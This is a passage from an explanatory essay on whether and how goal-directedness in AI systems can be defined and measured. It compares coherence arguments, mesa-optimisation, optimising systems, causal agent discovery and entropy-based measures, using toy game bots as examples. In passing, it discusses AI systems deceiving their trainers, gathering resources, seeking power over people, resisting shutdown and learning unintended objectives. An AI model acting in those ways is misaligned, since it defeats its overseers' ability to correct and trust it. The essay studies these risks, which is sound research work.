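The theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, is about choices between lotteries, each of which yields various outcomes with known probabilities. It places four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it prefers *A* to *C*.
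- Continuity: if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good to it as *B*.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into *A* and *B*, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them it prefers.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it gave each outcome *o* a number *U*(*o*) and picked the lottery with the highest expected utility, Σ *p*(*o*)*U*(*o*). Researchers call such an agent coherent. An incoherent agent can throw away things it values. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up $150 poorer in the same place.

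Ngo was responding to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky reasoned that any process strong enough to produce a very capable AI would also remove blunders that humans could easily spot, so the AI would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. It seems to follow almost directly that such an AI would relentlessly pursue a goal.

Shah objected to that last step, arguing that maximising a utility function isn't enough to make behaviour goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that isn't goal-directed.

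We can show this with the Replayer, the bot that plays back a recording of 100 moves. Let *h*\* be the complete history of the quiet game, with every state and action from turn 1 to turn 100. Now define a utility function:

*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and 0 otherwise.

The Replayer produces *h*\* with certainty, so its expected utility is 1, and no strategy can do better. This utility function works for only one village, but a slightly longer one works for all of them. It gives one point for each turn on which the agent takes the action the Replayer would take after the same history, and zero otherwise. The Replayer then scores 100 in every possible village, even when it is picking at bare ground, and a bot that departs from the recording once scores 99. We can construct a function like this for any fixed policy, including Shah's example of a robot that only twitches.

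The trick works because the utility function is a copy of the policy. We have to know what the Replayer will do before we can write the function down, so the function can't help us predict anything. Shah argued that the theorem alone gives us no reason to expect goal-directed AI. He didn't deny that people might build it, but he thought the case for expecting it has to come from facts about how people build and train these systems.

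### Which utility functions should count?

One reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. *a simple toy coherence theorem*, a post from 2024, considers an agent in a deterministic world where only the state at some final time has value. Suppose the agent could move from any state to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. For this behaviour to be optimal, each state must be at least as good as every other, so all states must be equally good. The post proves that a policy is optimal only when all final states are equally good if and only if its inconsistent choices link all those states together.

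The same reasoning works in the village game. Suppose that only the number of sacks in the barn after turn 100 has value, and let *U*(*n*) be the value of *n* sacks. If we remove the nearest sack from the quiet game, the Hoarder spends 14 + 20 + 26 + 30 = 90 turns on the next four and finishes with four, although it could have finished with two. If this is optimal, *U*(4) is at least *U*(2). In the village with the river, it finishes with two when it could have had four, so if that is optimal, *U*(2) is at least *U*(4). Both results can be optimal only if *U*(2) = *U*(4). If we move the bridge so far away that the Hoarder is still walking home on turn 100, it finishes with none, and for that to be optimal too, *U*(0) must equal them. Similar villages extend this equality to the other totals. The Hoarder therefore maximises no utility function over the final total, except one that gives every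 total the same value.

However, this proof treats two sacks in one village as the same outcome as two sacks in another. If *U* may also depend on whether the village has a river, the contradiction disappears. Ngo makes the same point about the traveller, who returns to San Francisco slightly older and with new memories. Strictly speaking, this is a different state from the one the traveller left, so the round trip need not be inconsistent. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, because the theorem doesn't specify them.

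Restricting utility to momentary states also rules out some sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. There may be no single moment at which the state of the world shows whether she succeeded. Letting utility depend on whole histories allows us to describe her goal, but then the Replayer qualifies again too. Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead use Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later added that he stood by the broad argument but was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence, over states and over histories, were useful.

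Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by the LessWrong user Ronny, keeps all the utility functions but considers whether they help explain behaviour. It proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility. "Best" can mean requiring the least computation. Someone could work out a chess program's next move by executing its code on paper, but thinking about how to win is far quicker. "Best" can also mean shortest. A program that predicts the twitching robot needs only to print "twitch" repeatedly, while one that models the whole world and then selects the twitch with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate.

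The proposal resembles Dennett's intentional stance, with a computer program in place of a human interpreter. Its measure of length depends on the programming language, but Ronny notes that switching languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount. That amount should matter little for a large system, but the Hoarder's whole script is only four lines long, so the amount could be larger than the difference we are trying to measure.

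Shah answered that the definition based on ease of prediction counts too many things as goal-directed. Many of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, but that is no reason to conclude that the laptops might take over the world. This is a good objection to a definition that depends on the observer's knowledge. It doesn't apply to the definition based on the shortest program, because attributing goals to a laptop summarises its behaviour poorly, whatever its owner thinks.

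Grace (2021) defends the original argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, taking goal-directedness to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. In her view, coherence arguments describe a pressure, since an agent that keeps losing things it values has a reason to change. Training can exert a similar pressure from outside. If the trainer scores only the results, agents that go round in circles will score badly and training will tend to eliminate them. These are reasonable grounds for expecting many trained systems to have goals, but they concern how agents are produced and don't establish which finished agents have goals.

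### Five tests for a definition

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and alignment researchers had written on the subject. They extracted five tests for any proposed definition:

- *What goals are.* The possible goals can't include every utility function. They must be a narrower set, or something else altogether, such as conditions that the system represents in its own concepts.
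- *Explainability.* The definition should provide a way to explain a system by its goals, and the advantage of this explanation over a mechanical one should grow as the system becomes more goal-directed.
- *Generalisation.* The more goal-directed a system is, the better its behaviour should adapt when its surroundings change.
- *Far-sightedness.* The more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be.
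- *Competence.* A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but its efficiency in moving toward the goal should increase with goal-directedness.

Far-sightedness is the only one of these criteria specific to alignment research. A psychologist would call a rat goal-directed if it presses a lever for food that arrives a second later, and Dennett's theory doesn't depend on timescale either. Alignment researchers care about timescale because they worry about AI systems gathering resources or deceiving their trainers, and a system gains little from either unless it takes later consequences into account. This makes the criterion useful for studying risk, but it seems better to treat timescale as a separate property. Otherwise, asking whether a system has a long-term goal would partly repeat the question of whether it has a goal at all.

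The test of competence allows for bad chess players, who want to win as much as good ones do. Its second half is more debatable. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the best 10% of available actions instead of always taking the best one. It would give up some efficiency to avoid the side effects of extreme solutions, but would often still achieve its goal.

### Definitions by inner structure

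Some researchers define goals by what happens inside the system. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system does this. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. In their terms, the cap has been "optimized" for the purpose of holding water, but it has no goal because it "optimizes" for nothing.

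They draw the same distinction in living things. Plants only follow heuristics that evolution selected, whereas human brains also search for ways to achieve objectives, sometimes ones that conflict with evolution's, as when people decide not to have children.

The distinction matters for AI because training might produce a neural network that itself searches, with an objective that nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek either doors or red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors.

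They also accept Shah's point in their own terms. Even a brick has a "behavioural objective" if the objective is to do whatever the brick does. They think a system with an internal search is more likely to have an objective worth knowing about, but acknowledge it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

By this definition, the Hoarder contains one or two small optimisers, even though its script never mentions the final total. Rule 4 sends it toward the *nearest* visible grain, so the program has to compare the distances of all the sacks in view and choose the smallest. If it can find its way round a river, it probably also searches through possible paths for the shortest. The objectives are to find a close sack and a short route, and neither search depends on how much grain the bot will end up with. It is therefore more useful to ask what a program searches for, and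 among which possibilities, than whether it is an optimiser.

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) sets a much higher standard, with six criteria:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
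- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: the whole system works toward carrying out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo treats each criterion as a matter of degree. The Hoarder has a little flexibility, since it follows a sack that someone drags away, but it has no plan that it could revise. It is arguably coherent, because it carries out one rule at a time and its rules never conflict, but it has no plan to unify its actions. The Planner does well on planning and consequentialism. On scale, it looks no further than turn 100, and its self-awareness is limited to a marker on a map. The criteria describe the kind of agent that might seek power over people, which was Ngo's subject. They are too strict for a general definition, because a dog digging under a fence would do poorly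 on several of them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness by how neatly a goal is separated from the rest of the system. A clean system has something like a slot that contains the goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The Planner is built this way, since a programmer can replace its score formula without changing the search. In a messy system, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations activate, and it's hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

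Carlsmith relates this to the word "sphex-ish", after a genus of digger wasps with a rigid nesting routine. A sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal but relies on brittle heuristics that stop serving the goal when the inputs change slightly. He thinks sphex-ishness is a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do a task they have never seen before, but they also take a cookie just because they walked past the jar. Heuristics can work better than reasoning in familiar conditions. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb may beat one who reasons through every trade, but then do badly when trading cryptocurrency.

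By this standard, the Hoarder is sphex-ish about filling its barn, because a river with a distant bridge is enough to make it fail. Having fixed rules doesn't explain this failure since, as Carlsmith notes, behaviour on autopilot can still be flexible enough to serve a goal in new conditions. Messy goals don't guarantee safety either, since humans have them and still seek power.

### Definitions by effect

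Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation only by where a system ends up. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting points, its "basin of attraction", toward a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so after disturbances. The system includes both the thing doing the work and the thing it works on. For example, a team of builders and their half-finished house together form an optimising system, because the house gets built even if a storm knocks down a wall. A capped bottle isn't an optimising system with respect to holding water, because nothing refills it if somebody pours the water out.

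Flint's definition develops the older idea of persistence, and the Hoarder easily meets it. The system is the bot together with its village, and the target is a barn containing all the grain that was in view. The river doesn't change this, because the Hoarder would still bring in all six sacks, though it would need 82 + 14 + 20 + 26 + 30 + 42 = 214 turns. It fails only when there is a deadline, and the definition doesn't include one. The Replayer doesn't qualify, because a push one square sideways on open ground leaves it one square off course for the rest of the game.

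*Goal-Directedness*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, also describes a kind of goal-directedness that scripts could have. Agents with this "implicit" goal-directedness contain no representation of a goal, but their policies make their surroundings converge on certain states.

Flint's definition is broad enough that a growing tree and a spreading epidemic also count as optimising systems. Flint accepts this and treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within optimising systems, but the definition doesn't distinguish that class from the rest, which is what we wanted it to do. It also doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent. When the Hoarder fills its barn, the bot, the grain and the ground are all parts of one system that tends toward a full barn.

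### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a definition that does identify the agent. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would have a different policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to plug a pipe is not, because it would have the same shape if the pipe were wider.

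Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

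If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so it should go right. The experiment then has several steps:

1. Change where the cheese tends to be, from *q* = 0.9 to *q* = 0.1, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time, and the mouse switches to left.
2. Restore the cheese and change the ice instead, so that the mouse usually slips (*p* = 0.25). Going left is again the better choice, and the mouse switches.
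3. Make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, and change the ice again. The mouse no longer adapts. It cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
4. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice, and move the cheese again. The mouse doesn't adapt now either, which shows that its earlier changes were for the sake of what its choice would bring about.

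The choice of direction therefore counts as a decision, and the cheese as its goal. Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its final goal.

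The experiment has to change what the Hoarder's actions lead to. Moving a sack doesn't do this. The bot walks somewhere else, but it is applying the same policy to a new observation. Suppose instead that each deposit now destroys a sack already in the barn rather than adding one. The Hoarder will keep making deposits because nothing in its four rules depends on what a deposit does, so by itself it isn't an agent in this sense.

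Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on two similar cases, though they don't discuss game scripts. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt. A policy that an AI system learned by trial and error generally won't adapt to a changed environment either, once training has ended and the policy is frozen. However, the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, and training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, and they also count the training process as one. They think that simple agents often "derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them".

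If we include the Hoarder's programmer, the verdict may change in the same way. The programmer would probably rewrite rule 1 after learning that deposits now destroy grain. But if players enjoy watching a greedy rival ruin itself, the programmer may leave the script alone and change it only when players get bored. The combined system would then be adapting to entertain players, which is a different goal from the one we expected. If a tournament that kept the highest scorers had produced the same four rules, a new tournament under the new scoring would produce different rules, and the goal would be the score. If a random generator had produced them, nothing would adapt.

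Whether to include the programmer in the test depends on what we want to predict. The programmer's responses matter a great deal for predicting what the studio will release next year. But the programmer can't help a copy of the Hoarder that runs tonight in a village nobody foresaw, so we should test the script alone to predict what it will do. Forecasts about AI systems resisting shutdown are usually of this second kind.

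Only the Planner passes the test, provided it learns about the change. Once its model includes the new effect of deposits, it stops making harmful ones. Its code is as fixed as the Hoarder's, but it still passes because Kenton and colleagues define a decision rule as a mapping from the information available at one particular decision, and they treat what the agent has learned about how the world works as part of what shapes that rule. On this reading, an AI agent with frozen parameters could also qualify if it changed its behaviour after someone told it that a tool now works differently.

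*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by contrast, ignores how a machine was created. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state and has to rely on beliefs about it. The paper classes a machine as an agent if we can consistently interpret its internal states as such beliefs and its outputs as the best responses to them. The POMDP doesn't have to match the machine's real surroundings, so we can consistently interpret even a machine with no outputs as influencing the world. This definition avoids arguments about who built the machine, but it brings back some of the looseness Shah complained about, since a machine can count as solving a problem it doesn't face.

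A more recent proposal combines inner structure with experiments. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, places systems on a continuum from simple physical processes to organisms and current AI. It proposes using interventions to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". The Hoarder stores its barn's location, but it's doubtful that it stabilises this information, because nothing in the script would detect or repair a change to the coordinates. Nothing would detect or repair a change to the Planner's score formula either. The criterion excludes both bots if stabilising a goal means protecting the record of it, but both arguably meet it if stabilising means keeping the world near the state that the record describes. Another recent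 approach measures how fully a system uses its abilities for a goal that someone gives it.

### Which definitions admit the Hoarder?

| Definition | Does the Hoarder qualify? |
|---|---|
| Maximises some utility function | Yes, and so does every other bot |
| Maximises a utility function over the final total | No, unless all totals are equally good |
| Goal is the shortest explanation (Ronny) | Probably not, since its script is so short |
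| Searches by an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | Only in choosing a near sack and a short route |
| Six criteria (Ngo) | Barely, with some flexibility |
| Clean or messy goal-directedness (Carlsmith) | Not clean, and brittle about filling the barn |
| Optimising system (Flint) | Yes, together with its village |
| Adapts to different consequences (Kenton and colleagues) | Not alone, but possibly with its programmer |
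| Stores and stabilises goal information (ICLR workshop paper) | It stores the barn's location, but may not stabilise it |

Even the definitions that count the Hoarder as goal-directed give it different goals. Under Flint's definition, its goal is a barn full of the grain in view, however long that takes, while under the definition by search, its goal is a nearby sack. None of these definitions gives the Hoarder by itself, in every village, the goal of having as much grain as possible on turn 100. The system has that goal only if it also includes something else that responds to the score, such as a tournament or a programmer who wants the bot to win.

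## Can goal-directedness be calculated from behaviour?

On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. A prediction gives a probability to each thing the system might do next, so we can measure how good the prediction was by how much probability it gave to what the system actually did. Several research groups have built measures of goal-directedness on this idea. The measures differ mainly in which rival explanation the goal-based predictions have to beat.

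### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with rules. They call a system a "device" when they describe it as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". They call it an "agent", a narrower use of the word than the textbook one, when they describe it by the utility function it pursues. Both descriptions are available for any system, so the calculation shows which one better explains a record of inputs *x* and outputs *y*:

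1. List the possible devices and give each device *d* a weight *w<sub>d</sub>*, so that the weights add up to 1. The devices' joint prediction is the weighted average *M<sub>d</sub>*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w<sub>d</sub>* *d*(*y* | *x*), where *d*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that device *d* would have produced this record.
2. List the possible utility functions and weight them in the same way. For each function *u*, work out a near-optimal policy, which takes a best action with probability 1 − *ε* and some other action with probability *ε*. Average over all values of *ε*, since nobody knows how error-prone the agent is. This gives *π<sub>u</sub>*, and the agents' joint prediction is *M<sub>g</sub>*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w<sub>u</sub>* *π<sub>u</sub>*(*y* | *x*).
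3. Give the two averages, or "mixtures", a prior probability of ½ each. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M<sub>g</sub>* / (*M<sub>d</sub>* + *M<sub>g</sub>*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they steered around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device senses only the cell in front of it (a wall, an empty space or one of the balloons) and its own last move, which gives 24 possible contexts and more than 10¹⁴ rule tables. The device mixture learns the table as it goes. It gives each of the four moves a probability of ¼ the first time a context comes up. Once a context has led to the same move *n* times without exception, that move gets a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4). The agent mixture has only four goals, one for each balloon.

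The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln *M*. A lower number means that the explanation gave the recorded moves a higher probability.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

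For the straight path, the difference is 6.85, so the agent mixture made the record *e*<sup>6.85</sup>, or about 940, times as probable as the device mixture did. The probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.999. The roundabout path also counts as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. A short rule predicts the wall-follower's path much better than a desire to avoid walls does. The random path gets a probability of 0.92 for "device" although both mixtures predict it badly, so a high probability shows only that one mixture predicted the path better than the other.

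In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to a different one. Many of these moves look like mistakes under any single goal, so the agent mixture scores 92.14 against 64.49 for the devices, where lower is better. The calculation would therefore class anyone who changes their mind as a device. To fix this, Orseau and colleagues added a switching model, in which the goal changes at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). This lowers the agent score to 30.30, well below the devices' score. The chance of switching has to be small, because if goals could change freely, a series of goals like "reach the next square" would explain any path. With squares as the possible goals, the Hoarder in the quiet game would look like a switching agent with ten targets in 100 turns (five sacks, and the barn after each one).

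The result also depends on which devices and goals are on the lists. A device that senses one cell ahead can't head for a sack ten squares away, so the Hoarder might count as an agent only because its own script isn't listed. Suppose we add the script to the devices and "collect as much grain as possible, as early as possible" to the goals. In the quiet game, the script and the goal predict the Hoarder's moves about equally well, so the answer stays close to our initial weights. At the river, roughly the first thirty steps toward the bridge are mistakes for anyone with that goal, but the script predicts all of them, so the device explanation fits better. If we then add the goal "reach the nearest grain in sight", the agent explanation again fits about as well.

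When two explanations predict behaviour equally well, the result depends on the weight given to each. Orseau and colleagues suggest halving an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its description. They place the thermostat on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The Hoarder is also near the borderline. They place the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, on the agent side. Without any search, this network plays Go at a high level by reacting to the position on the board. Listing its parameters would take a great deal of space, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so a purely reactive system can count as an agent under this measure.

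Weighting by length causes a problem if the list of devices includes every possible program. A planner with a goal written into it is also a program that turns inputs into outputs, so it's on the list too. Its description as a device is longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of the planning code, however long we watch it. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for computing time as well as length, which reduces the problem. They accept that the result depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power, and they call it a subjective probability.

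### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) introduce maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

To calculate it, we need to know what a pursuer of the goal would do, but a goal doesn't determine this by itself, because some pursuers are more competent than others. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by considering every level of success that an agent could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, since any other policy would build in assumptions for which we have no evidence. Randomness here means entropy, −Σ *π*(*d*) ln *π*(*d*), where *π*(*d*) is the probability of decision *d*. We want to maximise this while holding the expected utility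 Σ *π*(*d*)*U*(*d*) at a fixed level and keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. With multipliers *β* and *λ* for the two constraints, the maximum is where

−ln *π*(*d*) − 1 + *βU*(*d*) − *λ* = 0,

which means that *π*(*d*) is proportional to *e*<sup>*βU*(*d*)</sup>. The number *β* measures competence. At *β* = 0 the agent acts at random, and as *β* grows it becomes more and more likely to take the best action. MEG uses whichever *β* predicts the system best:

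MEG = max<sub>*β*</sub> E[ Σ ( ln *π<sub>β</sub>*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

The sum runs over all the system's decisions, *n* is the number of options at each one, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues' example is a mouse in the middle of a row, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes toward it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The predicted probability of going toward the cheese is therefore

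*e*<sup>*β*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*β*</sup> + *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>).

The prediction is best when this equals 0.8. Then *e*<sup>2*β*</sup> = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so *β* = ln 2. The score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, *β* grows without limit, the predicted probability approaches 1, and the score is 0 − ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.69. (The other mouse's *β* was also ln 2, but this is a coincidence.) Since *e*<sup>0.69</sup> is about 2, predicting from the goal gives each of this mouse's moves twice the probability that chance does.

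A toy that follows a single rule, to move toward the smell, always gets the cheese too, so it scores 0.69 like the mouse. A planner that imagines going left and right, then picks the direction that ends in cheese, also scores 0.69. MEG depends only on the policy, and in this row the toy and the planner have the same policy. In the quiet game, the Hoarder, the Planner and the Replayer would get identical scores for any goal we tried, because all three make the same 100 moves. Chance is a weak baseline, and any rule that regularly leads to an outcome will beat it. A high MEG score is therefore good evidence that behaviour isn't random with respect to an outcome, but no evidence that a planner produced it rather than a script.

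MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the measure. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best *β* is then half as large. A system scores zero for any outcome that it can't affect. The score is never negative, and its maximum is the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions. In the village game, with seven actions on each of 100 turns, that limit is 100 ln 7, or about 195. Larger problems allow higher scores, so scores from different games aren't directly comparable. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since it's just as far from random. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign to the score of such a policy.

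For longer tasks, they calculate the value of each action by assuming that the agent will be equally error-prone later on. They then adjust *β* step by step, raising it if the real policy earns more utility than the predicted one and lowering it if the real policy earns less. If the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the program also adjusts the network to find the goal that fits best. This search can miss that goal, so its result is a lower bound. They also prove a theorem about intermediate goals, which is relevant to how far ahead we have to look for evidence of a distant goal.

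One test of MEG used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right one, with a cliff between them along the top row. 30% of the time, wind blows the agent one square further up than its chosen move. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square, and −1 for any other square. In one experiment, the agent moved at random a proportion *ε* of the time and otherwise followed the best policy. With *ε* = 0.1, the MEG score was 2.4 for the game's own reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function the search found. These fell to 0.20 and 2.9 at *ε* = 0.5, and both were below 0.1 at *ε* = 0.9.

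The other experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the game's reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the scores in the middle column fall because more policies do well as the task gets easier, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The score does rise slightly at four squares. In the first row, the search found a goal that fits worse than the game's own reward, so it evidently missed the best one.

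A perfect policy with one goal square scores 37.8 for the game's reward, but only 2.4 if 10% of its moves are random. A likely reason is that a random step beside a cliff can lose a lot of reward. The calculation sets *β* so that the predicted policy gets as little reward as the real one. This makes the predicted policy prone to mistakes everywhere, whereas the real one makes the best move most of the time. The score therefore depends on the pattern of an agent's mistakes as well as their number.

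### Comparison with random policies

Both of these measures need a list of possible goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose one that doesn't. They imagine generating policies in several ways. One is to choose an action for every state at random. Another is to choose a reward at random for every transition between states and then work out a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards. The goal-directedness of a policy *π* is the ratio

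*G*(*π*) = *P*(*π* | random rewards) / *P*(*π* | random actions).

*G* can't be calculated directly for a game of any real size, so the researchers train a classifier on examples of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that *π* came from random rewards, then *G* = *p*/(1 − *p*), by Bayes' rule. A policy with *p* = 0.9 has a goal-directedness of 9. In another version, only a few transitions carry a significant reward, so an optimal policy must look several steps ahead to reach them.

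The researchers first tried this in small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always stay where it was. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put. Policies that were optimal for some reward stayed put less often and passed through states with more ways out. The classifiers weren't good enough at distinguishing policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

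The results were less encouraging in a game where a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. A classifier learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense rewards. But when Xu and Rivera took trained taxi policies and changed 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings barely changed. They also swapped the actions in pairs, so that the taxi stood still in the same places but otherwise drove differently, and the ratings still didn't change. They concluded that the classifiers were responding to something like how often a policy stays put. By that criterion, the cat that crouches at a mousehole all afternoon would get a low rating, while the Hoarder, which stands still in the quiet game only to pick up or deposit, would get a high one.

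They also fine-tuned copies of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (roughly, every word), and others on only one or ten random tokens. A classifier using the models' internal activity ranked the copies correctly by how sparse their feedback had been, even for models trained on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse feedback leaves a recognisable trace, but not that the trace is a goal, because getting feedback on one word instead of all of them doesn't require a model to look any further ahead. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a common trace, since different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means.

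### Which goal, and in which situations?

Rajcic and Søgaard also test MEG on awkward versions of the mouse example, including one with no cheese in the grid. Wandering at random is then as good a way to get cheese as any other, so we can't distinguish it from a search. MEG gives every policy a zero here, as the theorem about outcomes that a system can't affect requires. They point out that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed and we can't conclude from the score that the mouse lacks the goal.

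In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whether it goes left or right. Both directions have the same expected utility, so the formula predicts a fifty-fifty choice for every value of *β*, and the score is zero again. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on the model, since left and right are different routes and the model could count the route as part of the outcome.

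MacDermott and colleagues answer both cases well because they regard MEG as a measure of evidence. A low score means these variables provide little evidence of a goal, but the system may still have one, like the cat at the empty mousehole. It would help to report the highest attainable score next to the actual one. The mouse in the grid without cheese would then score 0 out of 0, while a mouse that wandered at random past cheese would score 0 out of 0.69.

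Rajcic and Søgaard's question about whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece is harder to answer. The same problem arose in CliffWorld when the goal was four squares wide and the optimal policy went to the nearest of them. The policy scored 18.9 for the goal that the experimenters had set, but 35.4 for the best-fitting goal, which favoured only the nearest squares. The narrow goal scores higher because fewer policies would achieve it. So when we use MEG to search for the goal, it tends to find the narrowest one that fits the behaviour, even if the policy was calculated from a wider one. In the village, MEG would score "collect these five sacks" above "collect grain" until we varied the villages.

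At the extreme, this is Shah's point about utility functions that copy a policy. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can be any function of the policy's own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the sacks end up. But the observer has to choose those variables. Someone who records the Hoarder's position but not the contents of its barn may get a misleadingly low score, and counting the sacks can give a different result from recording only whether the barn is full.

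The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves take them to different parts of the world. In the village with the river, a single choice at the start commits the Hoarder to 82 turns on one sack. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how a system behaves when an experimenter changes its surroundings, which might distinguish a real goal from one that happens to fit the usual conditions. This would bring MEG closer to Kenton and colleagues' proposed test of whether an agent adapts when its actions have different effects.

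Rajcic and Søgaard's last example has two mice. If they compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations in MEG assume one decision-maker in an environment that doesn't reason about it. Methods from game theory can handle several decision-makers, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious limitation for measuring AI agents that deal with people and with each other. It matters much less for the village's scripted characters, because the Raider follows fixed rules and we can treat it as part of the Hoarder's environment.

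### What behaviour can't reveal

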